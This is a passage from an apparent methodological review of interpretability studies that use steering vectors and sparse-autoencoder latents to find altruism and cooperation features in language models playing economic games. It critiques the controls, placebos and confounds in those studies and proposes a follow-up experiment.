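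- *A coherence check.* Broken text can pass for a loss of the trait. For another Qwen latent, the philosophical vocabulary almost vanished at high strength, but 89% of those answers were word loops or nonsense. Common detectors, which look for repeated words and very short answers, found no fault in some text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal, so the check should also measure variety.
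- *Unrelated placebo tasks.* Steering may change something more basic than the trait. A recipe for tomato soup reveals general damage. For self-interest, the researcher should also ask the model which of two numbers is larger, or have it divide 100 points between two strangers. If steering changes those answers as well, it may affect how the model handles numbers or unequal splits.
- *A prompting baseline.* An instruction gives the effect a scale. Telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be selfish lowered its average gift by 24 units in the Dictator Game, so a direction that lowers it by 3 is a weak handle on the behaviour. Prompting does not help to decide whether the model normally uses the direction.
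- *Scoring by choices.* The main result should be the payoff that the model chose. When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness, the judge's ratings and the model's choices moved in opposite directions.

As with the latents, the researcher should choose the steering strength using one set of games and measure the effect using another. *AxBench* splits its instructions this way.

### Why successful steering is not proof of use

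Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's gift in the Dictator Game depends only on its activation along one direction, p, which represents its own payoff:

gift = 50 − 5(h · p)

A researcher steers with a latent whose direction d has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with p. Adding 20d adds 6 along p and cuts the gift by 30 units. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction of the same length typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with p and changes the gift by 2 units. The latent easily passes the random control, and its dose-response is exactly linear.

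Yet the latent may be inactive whenever the model plays the game, in which case ablating it changes nothing. Even if it has a value of 2, ablating it raises the gift by only 3 units. The steering result shows that the direction can control the gift, but not that the latent helps to set the gift in an ordinary game. The same caution applies to causal edits with partly frozen SAEs and to steering with the toxic persona latent, since both show what changing the activations can do.

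To show that the model normally uses a latent, the researcher has to keep the latent's activation within the range that the model produces without steering. The latent should be active in unsteered games at the point where the model chooses, and ablating it there should change the choice more than ablating other equally active latents does.

Patching between two games that differ only in their payoffs is a more precise test. In the first game, choosing Teal gives the model 80 points and the other player 20. In the second, it splits the points equally. Suppose that replacing one layer's whole activation with that from the other game changes 30 of 40 choices, and replacing only the latent changes 3. The latent then accounts for about a tenth of the layer's effect on the choice.

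When ablating one latent has no effect, the researcher should also try removing related latents together, because one may compensate for the loss of another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to concern philosophical or introspective language. Subtracting any one of them at strength 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact, but subtracting all three produced text laid out like a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of the content. Under strict criteria, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of similar strength and none of 360 for five other sets of three latents.

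Part of that contrast comes from strength, since three latents together push nearly twice as hard as one. When the strengths were roughly equal, the single latent tested produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers. That is still a lower rate than 7 of 72, but the margins of error just overlap. It is reasonable to conclude that if ablating one latent has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, and that a trait spread over several latents could survive the loss of any one of them.

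## Cooperation and self-interest in economic games

Most published features for altruism or cooperation come from models playing economic games, where the payoffs show who benefits from each choice. There is good evidence that changing these features changes what a model does, but much weaker evidence that they represent altruism or cooperation. Many of the results could instead reflect the wording of a persona, the name of an option or a preference for equal shares.

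### Altruism latents in Llama

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these studies. They used SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 8.4 million latents in total, and looked for latents that distinguish a prompt casting the model as "generous" from one casting it as "selfish". For each pair of prompts, they subtracted one activation from the other at the last token and projected the difference onto each latent's direction:

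score = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d

They repeated this with eight variations of the pair, which changed the sum of money, the adjectives or the wording of the task. They kept a latent if it was active, ranked among the top 1,000 in its layer for all nine pairs, and had a score with the same sign every time. From these, they took the 2,048 with the largest average scores, or 0.024% of all latents.

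Using nine pairs guards against selecting a latent because of one pair's wording, but every pair contains a persona word, so a latent that responds to any instruction to be selfish would still be selected. The generous prompt barely changes how much the model normally gives, and about 90% of the 27-point gap between the two personas comes from the selfish prompt, so "latents for instructed selfishness" would be more accurate than "altruism latents".

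Zhang and colleagues then sorted the candidate latents by their activity on standard benchmarks. They labelled 327 latents "System 1" for being relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and popular misconceptions, and 328 "System 2" for being more active on arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. The names come from the psychology of fast and slow thinking, though the researchers warn against assuming that the model thinks in either way.

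Activation patching then replaced the selected latents' values on the generous prompt with their values from the selfish prompt. Patching the System 2 latents lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, which is 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the System 1 latents lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equal number of random latents by 0.6.

The random latents came from the 1,393 candidates that had neither label. These latents had also distinguished the two personas, which makes the control strict in one way. But roughly three quarters of them lacked a label because they were rarely active on the benchmarks, and they may have changed less between the two prompts than the System 2 latents did. A latent can still score highly if its own value is the same under both prompts, because the score uses the difference between whole activations. Patching such a latent would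 do nothing. A control set whose total edit had the same length as the System 2 edit would have removed this possible difference.

Patching provides good evidence that the model uses the System 2 latents to follow a persona instruction. It does not show that the model uses them without a persona instruction, because the patched values came from a model instructed to be selfish. Testing this would require ablating the latents under the neutral prompt, but the reported patching is only between the two personas.

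Zhang and colleagues steered the model under the neutral prompt. They built a vector for each layer from the changes in the 655 labelled latents and added it at every layer except the first and last. Adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. At a strength of 1, the addition at each layer equals the natural difference in those latents. But the residual stream carries each addition forward, so they accumulate across layers, and the total change may be larger than any persona produces.

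### Transfer and placebo questions

The same vector changed behaviour in other games. In the Trust Game, an investor sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a common fund, and subtracting it lowered them.

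This is the broadest transfer any of these studies reports, but the games share a format. The model answers each prompt with one whole number, x, and in nearly all of the games a larger x leaves it with less, at least at first. A direction that merely favoured larger numbers would therefore also appear to transfer between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether steering crudely shifts all numbers by using three trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering barely changed the answers, which rules out such an effect. However, these questions have correct answers, and steering that cannot change an answer the model gives with high confidence may still affect choices that have no correct answer.

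Zhang and colleagues classed a latent as self-interested if any of the ten words it most promoted was on a list that included "zero", "low" and "small". The list for fairness included "50", "half" and "split". Patching the latents in these two classes changed gifts substantially, while patching latents for emotional words such as "hate" or "fun" had little effect. One of the self-interested latents, in layer 28, promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero". Because the model answers the game with a number, this latent may help it write the answer 0 rather than represent self-interest.

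The appendix has two tasks that would make better placebos. In one, the model splits $100 between a safe and a risky asset, and in the other, between today and next year. The model chooses x freely in both, and neither involves another person, so if steering towards generosity also raises x here, the vector affects more than altruism. Zhang and colleagues included the tasks because social preferences may correlate with attitudes to risk and time. They present the results only as a plot and don't discuss whether or how the choices changed.

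### Altruism or equal shares

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the model, as responder, for the smallest offer it would accept, and steering towards generosity raised that minimum. This result is hard to explain as altruism. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) points out that a responder who wants only money should accept any offer. An altruistic responder has even more reason to accept, since rejecting the offer also leaves the proposer with nothing.

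Dislike of inequality explains the result better. In a standard model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed, a player's satisfaction is

U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0)

Here a measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and b how much the player dislikes having more. A dictator who gives away g units out of 100, up to half, gets

U = 100 − g − b(100 − 2g)

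This utility rises with g whenever b is above 0.5, so a player with b above 0.5 gives exactly 50. A responder offered y, where y is at most 50, gets a utility of y − a(100 − 2y) by accepting and 0 by rejecting. The smallest acceptable offer is therefore 100a / (1 + 2a), which is 25 when a is 0.5 and about 33 when a is 1.

A vector that increased both a and b would move gifts towards 50 and raise the smallest acceptable offer, and both changes occurred. Zhang and colleagues allow for this explanation when they describe the effects as generous or "fairness-oriented", but if it is correct, the vector may not concern altruism at all. Other evidence also suggests that equality affects models' choices. Palmer and co-authors (2025) found that most models tend to choose equal splits in dictator-style games, and estimated that their aversion to inequality exceeds the level typical of people.

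A variant in which the recipient gets four times the gift could separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. Payoffs are equal at a gift of 20, so a player who only dislikes inequality would stop there. An altruist would have reason to give more, because each unit given up is worth four to the recipient. Zhang and colleagues ran this variant and found that steering raised gifts, but telling the two explanations apart depends on whether gifts rose above 20.

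### An altruism vector in Qwen

Sun and Zhang built a persona vector from text unrelated to games. They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers, with instructions to favour either others or oneself. They then added the vector at layer 20 while the model played the Dictator Game, and its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55.

A vector found in dilemmas that also works for dividing money has met a harder test of generality than one found in the Dictator Game itself. Dislike of inequality alone would not explain the $55, which is slightly more than an equal split.

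It is less clear that the vector is specific to altruism, because it also had a large effect on vocabulary. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per response without steering and 1.5 times at a strength of −3. "Kind" went from 0.02 times per response without steering to 1.1 at +3. The vector may therefore partly switch the model between the language of economics textbooks and that of kindness. Because the model had to justify its decision, this change in language could have caused the change in gifts. Making the model state the amount before anything else would test this. Sun and Zhang report no comparison with random directions and no placebo task, so it is also unclear how much steering with an unrelated vector of the same size would have changed the gifts.

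### Whether altruism and selfishness share an axis

Subtracting the altruism vector had weaker and less consistent effects than adding it. Gifts fell slightly as the strength decreased to −2, but rose again at more negative strengths in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one axis.

Much of this has simpler explanations. A model that gives $15 can cut its gift by only $15 but can raise it by $85. Strong steering in either direction also made responses less coherent, and an incoherent model may well give more than a selfish one.

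The way the vector was built also matters. Responses with selfish instructions had ratings and activations much like those with no instructions, so the vector mostly runs from the model's ordinary behaviour to altruism. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in Llama, where the ordinary gift was close to the generous one, so their vector mostly runs from ordinary behaviour to selfishness.

Suppose the activations for ordinary responses lie at (0, 0), those for altruistic responses at (3, 0) and those for selfish responses at (0, 3). The vector from ordinary to altruistic is (3, 0), and subtracting it from an ordinary activation gives (−3, 0). No prompt produces activations there, so there is little reason to expect selfish behaviour.

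Researchers could test directly whether selfishness and altruism lie on a single axis by using the three kinds of prompt that both teams already had (selfish, ordinary and altruistic). They would compute one vector from selfish to ordinary responses and another from ordinary to altruistic ones. If there is a single axis, the cosine similarity between these vectors should be close to that between two vectors for the same contrast, each computed from half the data. A similarity near zero would mean that the traits have separate directions. Neither paper reports this comparison. The best model for this test would give about 25 units by default, so that its gifts could increase or decrease.

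Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation for the asymmetry, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that adding a cooperative direction amplifies a process that is already active, while subtracting it can only suppress that process. In their own measurements, however, subtracting had the larger effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a 39% probability of cooperating. Adding 5 units of their direction raised it to 51%, and subtracting 5 units lowered it to 0.5%. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on the model, its default behavior and the vector, so traits are not always easier to add than to remove.

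### Saying and doing, self and other

Ratings of what a steered model says can exaggerate how much its choices have changed. In Sun and Zhang's Apology Game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. When the steering strength increased from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

For forgiveness, the ratings and choices moved in opposite directions in the Trust Game after a betrayal, and also when the model could pay to punish a partner or choose whom to play with. The vector clearly controls forgiving language, but Sun and Zhang's results give little reason to think it controls forgiving behaviour. Forgiveness is also harder to infer from payoffs than self-interest, because someone can forgive a partner who kept the money and still prefer not to send any more.

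Cooperation is also hard to interpret because it depends on what a player expects from others. An investor in the Trust Game profits whenever the partner returns more than a third of the tripled sum, so a selfish model that expects a generous partner will invest heavily. The increase from 16.4% to 43.2% in Llama could therefore reflect greater trust in the partner as easily as greater altruism. The Dictator Game avoids this ambiguity because the recipient makes no decision.

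Sun and Zhang's separate vectors for a model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects of others could help here. But they trained the expectation vector only on prompts about predicting other people, so its greater effect on predictions may partly reflect the prediction task itself. If the two vectors represent different things, the expectation vector should also have less effect than the altruism vector on the model's own gifts in the Dictator Game, but Sun and Zhang do not report that test.

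### The word "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide the best counterexamples in this literature. They had four models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then changed the description while keeping the payoffs the same. These are the rates of cooperation:

| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
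| Neutral description, options still called Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated every time only when one option was called "Cooperate". The smallest model defected nearly every time, but only when the prompt named the game. On six new social dilemmas with options called Circle and Square, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. A search for a cooperation feature that compared these models on the named game could easily have found a feature for a word in the prompt instead.

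The options' names also affected how the models' preferences changed across layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activations at each layer, to estimate which option the model favoured there. With the usual names, the smallest model favoured defecting for the first three quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95% before falling to 39% at the last layer. With the names Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared.

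They then looked for a direction that controls the choice. They took a difference of means, v, at layer 22 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaled it to length 1, and set the activation's component along it to a fixed value c at the last token:

h′ = h + (c − h · v)v

As c went from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the text stayed fluent. Steering with random directions had erratic effects. The original direction can therefore control whether the model cooperates.

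It is less certain that the model normally relies on this direction. Setting c to 0 removes the direction, and a table of sample outputs lists a probability of 38.9% at c = 0, compared with 37.6% for the unsteered model. The table does not make clear whether the c = 0 figure involved an intervention. If it did, removing the direction barely changed the probability.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also did not recover the original direction when they computed three new vectors from fresh prompts. The new vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.978 with one another but were nearly orthogonal to the original, and setting their components to 30 raised the probability of cooperating to at most 51%. A likely reason is that the fresh prompts contrasted opponents who had always defected with opponents who had always cooperated, so a difference of means would mostly capture what the opponent did.

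Results from other games make "cooperation" a doubtful name for the original direction. In the Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, while hunting a hare earns a guaranteed 3. Adding the direction made the model choose the hare, the less cooperative option, more often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos take this as evidence that the direction does more than encode the word "Defect". That seems right, but a direction for cooperation should have made the model choose the stag more often. The prompts showed both players repeating the same move, so the direction may represent departing from that move. This would fit both games if the repeated move in the Stag Hunt was the stag.

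The direction had no reliable effect in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. This is the expected result for a placebo, since cooperation is impossible in that game. Applying the direction to the version with Circle and Square would be the most informative test, but the reported interventions use only games with their usual names.

The story around a game can mislead in the same way as the option names. In the traditional Prisoner's Dilemma story, a prosecutor tempts two suspects to betray each other. In an informal experiment that gave this story to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, latents for deception were active under almost every strategy, though an initial comparison of fewer strategies had seemed to link them to the player who always defected. The police interrogation in the story is enough to explain this activity, whatever the model intends to do.

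### Projects called green and blue

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, avoided both the story and the usual option names by presenting the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between two investments. "Project green" was cooperation and "project blue" was defection. The study covered all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured the probability of defecting in the fourth. In Gemma-2B, Chojnacki steered with each of the 2,339 latents that were active somewhere in the prompt, and ran similar searches in two other models. These are some of the latents the study highlights:

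| Latent | Model | Defection, latent added | Defection, latent subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 50% | 47% |
| Environment | Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 95% |

The latents for "green" and "blue" had the largest effects in Gemma-2B. Chojnacki included them to check that steering worked, and they also show how easily a latent for a word can be mistaken for a latent for a strategy. The environment latents are probably an example. Chojnacki calls their appearance in two model families unexpected, but "green" is a common word for environmental causes, so adding an environment latent could easily make the model write "green". Swapping the colours so that blue meant cooperation would show whether these latents affect cooperation or word choice. The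 "sacrifice" latent needs the same test. It also responded to text about hope, victims and opposition to violence, and its effect did not generally increase steadily with steering strength.

The "trust" latent gave a useful negative result. It had a clear label and an obvious connection to the game, but it was inactive on the prompt and hardly affected the choice.

The study's main claim concerns a latent in Llama-3-8B for good and bad faith. The abstract and main text state that steering with it lowers defection by 28 percentage points, from 75% when the latent is subtracted to 47% when it is added. The appendix reverses these two percentages. It is therefore unclear whether the latent promotes cooperation or defection, and its label does not settle the question because it covers both good and bad faith.

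Steering with every active latent provides a good comparison group. Several latents shifted defection by more than 60 points, so shifts of 28 or 47 points are not exceptional for latents picked out of thousands. Chojnacki selected the latents and measured their effects on the same histories of one game, which probably inflates the effects.

### Accepting an offer as altruism

The label itself is the main problem in a study of social simulations. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct respond to offers in the Ultimatum Game. They labelled an accepted offer "high altruism" and a rejected one "low altruism". For an offer of 20 out of 100, the payoffs are:

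| Response | Model gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | 80 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

Accepting an unequal offer is better for both players than rejecting it, so a selfish model and an altruistic one should both accept. A model that rejects the offer may care about fairness or want to punish the proposer. The label therefore records whether a model tolerates unequal offers, and a probe trained on it cannot distinguish altruism from greed.

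The probe predicted held-out choices in the preference tasks with 82% accuracy. This accuracy may be weak evidence about what the model represents, because the size of the offer largely determines whether the model accepts. A rule based only on offer size might do as well or better, and Fan and colleagues do not report that baseline.

Fan and colleagues also amplified one SAE latent for altruism, and it became the most active latent, as one would expect. Without steering, it was not among the most active latents, which had labels such as "Economic tradeoffs and payoff structures in social contexts" that describe the topic of the prompt. Fan and colleagues take these latents as evidence of the mechanism behind the model's decisions, but latents for a topic would be active whether the model accepted or rejected.

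The steering results are more useful. Fan and colleagues could vary the smallest offer the model accepted from about 30 to 60 by adjusting the strength of the probe's direction. Worked examples with reasoning in the prompt moved it from about 10 to 40, so steering had no clear advantage over good prompting in this game. Both results concern the model's tolerance of unequal offers.

### Personas, prompts and other models

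In *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making*, Ji Ma (2025) extracted vectors for changes in a player's persona, such as from male to female, while a model played the Dictator Game. (A different Ma led the reasoning-feature study.) Manipulating these vectors substantially changed how those characteristics related to the model's decisions. If a contrast set for altruism has more women among its generous characters, the resulting direction could therefore represent gender and still change how much the model gives. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* found that the two players' genders affected how often a model accepted offers in the Ultimatum Game, so names and pronouns need balancing as much as the names of the options do.

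Default behaviour also varies so much between models that a result from one is weak evidence about the others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it changed unpredictably between versions of the same model. *Benevolent Dictators?* found that small changes to a prompt can also affect behaviour in the Dictator Game. The gap between Llama's default gift of 46% and Qwen's of 15% could therefore come from the models, the prompts or both.

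### Which controls the studies used

The table compares the five studies that look for a feature of altruism, cooperation or a related trait and describe their interventions in detail. "Held-out choice" means that the researchers chose the feature using one set of examples and measured its effect on another. "Not reported" means that the paper describes no such control.

| Study | Held-out choice | Counter-examples | Matched random control | Placebo | Transfer to other games | Second model |
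|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly: new games for steering, same prompts for patching | Not reported | Partly: same number of latents | Done, with fixed-answer questions | Done | Not done |
| Sun and Zhang | Done for the vector, unclear for the layer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Done | Not done |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Done | Done for behaviour, not for the direction | Partly: three random directions | Partly: Matching Pennies | Done, with mixed results | Partly: no interventions |
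| Chojnacki | Not done | Not reported | Partly: all active latents | Not reported | Not done | Done, with different latents |
| Fan and colleagues | Partly: held-out trials for the probe | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported for altruism | Not done |

All five studies show that some direction or set of latents can change choices in a game. Zhang and colleagues come closest to showing that a model uses its features, but only while it follows a persona instruction. Sun and Zhang have the best evidence that a feature generalises, because their vector came from outside the games. None of the studies shows that its feature is specific to the trait, and the only one with thorough counterexamples found that behaviour depended on a word.

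### The most useful next experiment

The largest gap in the evidence is specificity, and existing features are good enough to begin testing it. A researcher could use the published Llama latents and Qwen vector unchanged, fix the steering strengths in advance, and test them on choices between plans called Teal and Amber, balanced as in the earlier contrast set. The prompts would not mention a persona, a known game or cooperation, and the responses would contain no numbers.

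Three kinds of choice would separate the main explanations. In the table, 80/20 means 80 points for the model and 20 for the other player. Each cell gives the plan that steering towards generosity should favour:

| Choice | If the feature is altruism | If it is a liking for equal shares | If it is a word or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 or 50/50 for the model and another player | 50/50 | 50/50 | No consistent change |
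| 50/50 or 20/80 for the model and another player | 20/80 | 50/50 | No consistent change |
| 80/20 or 50/50 for two strangers | No change | 50/50 | No consistent change |

The second row matters most because altruism and equality favour different plans in it. With 400 choices of each kind, a share near one half has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the test could detect effects much weaker than those in the published studies. Editing random latents with the same activity, and by the same total amount, would show how much any comparable edit changes the choices.

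The researcher should then ablate the same features in unsteered games. If steering favours 20/80 in the second row but ablation changes nothing, the feature would be a specific way to make the model more altruistic, but the model would not appear to rely on it in normal play. If ablation also makes the model choose the larger share for itself more often, and the Qwen vector gives the same pattern as the Llama latents, that would be the first good evidence that language models have and use an altruism feature.
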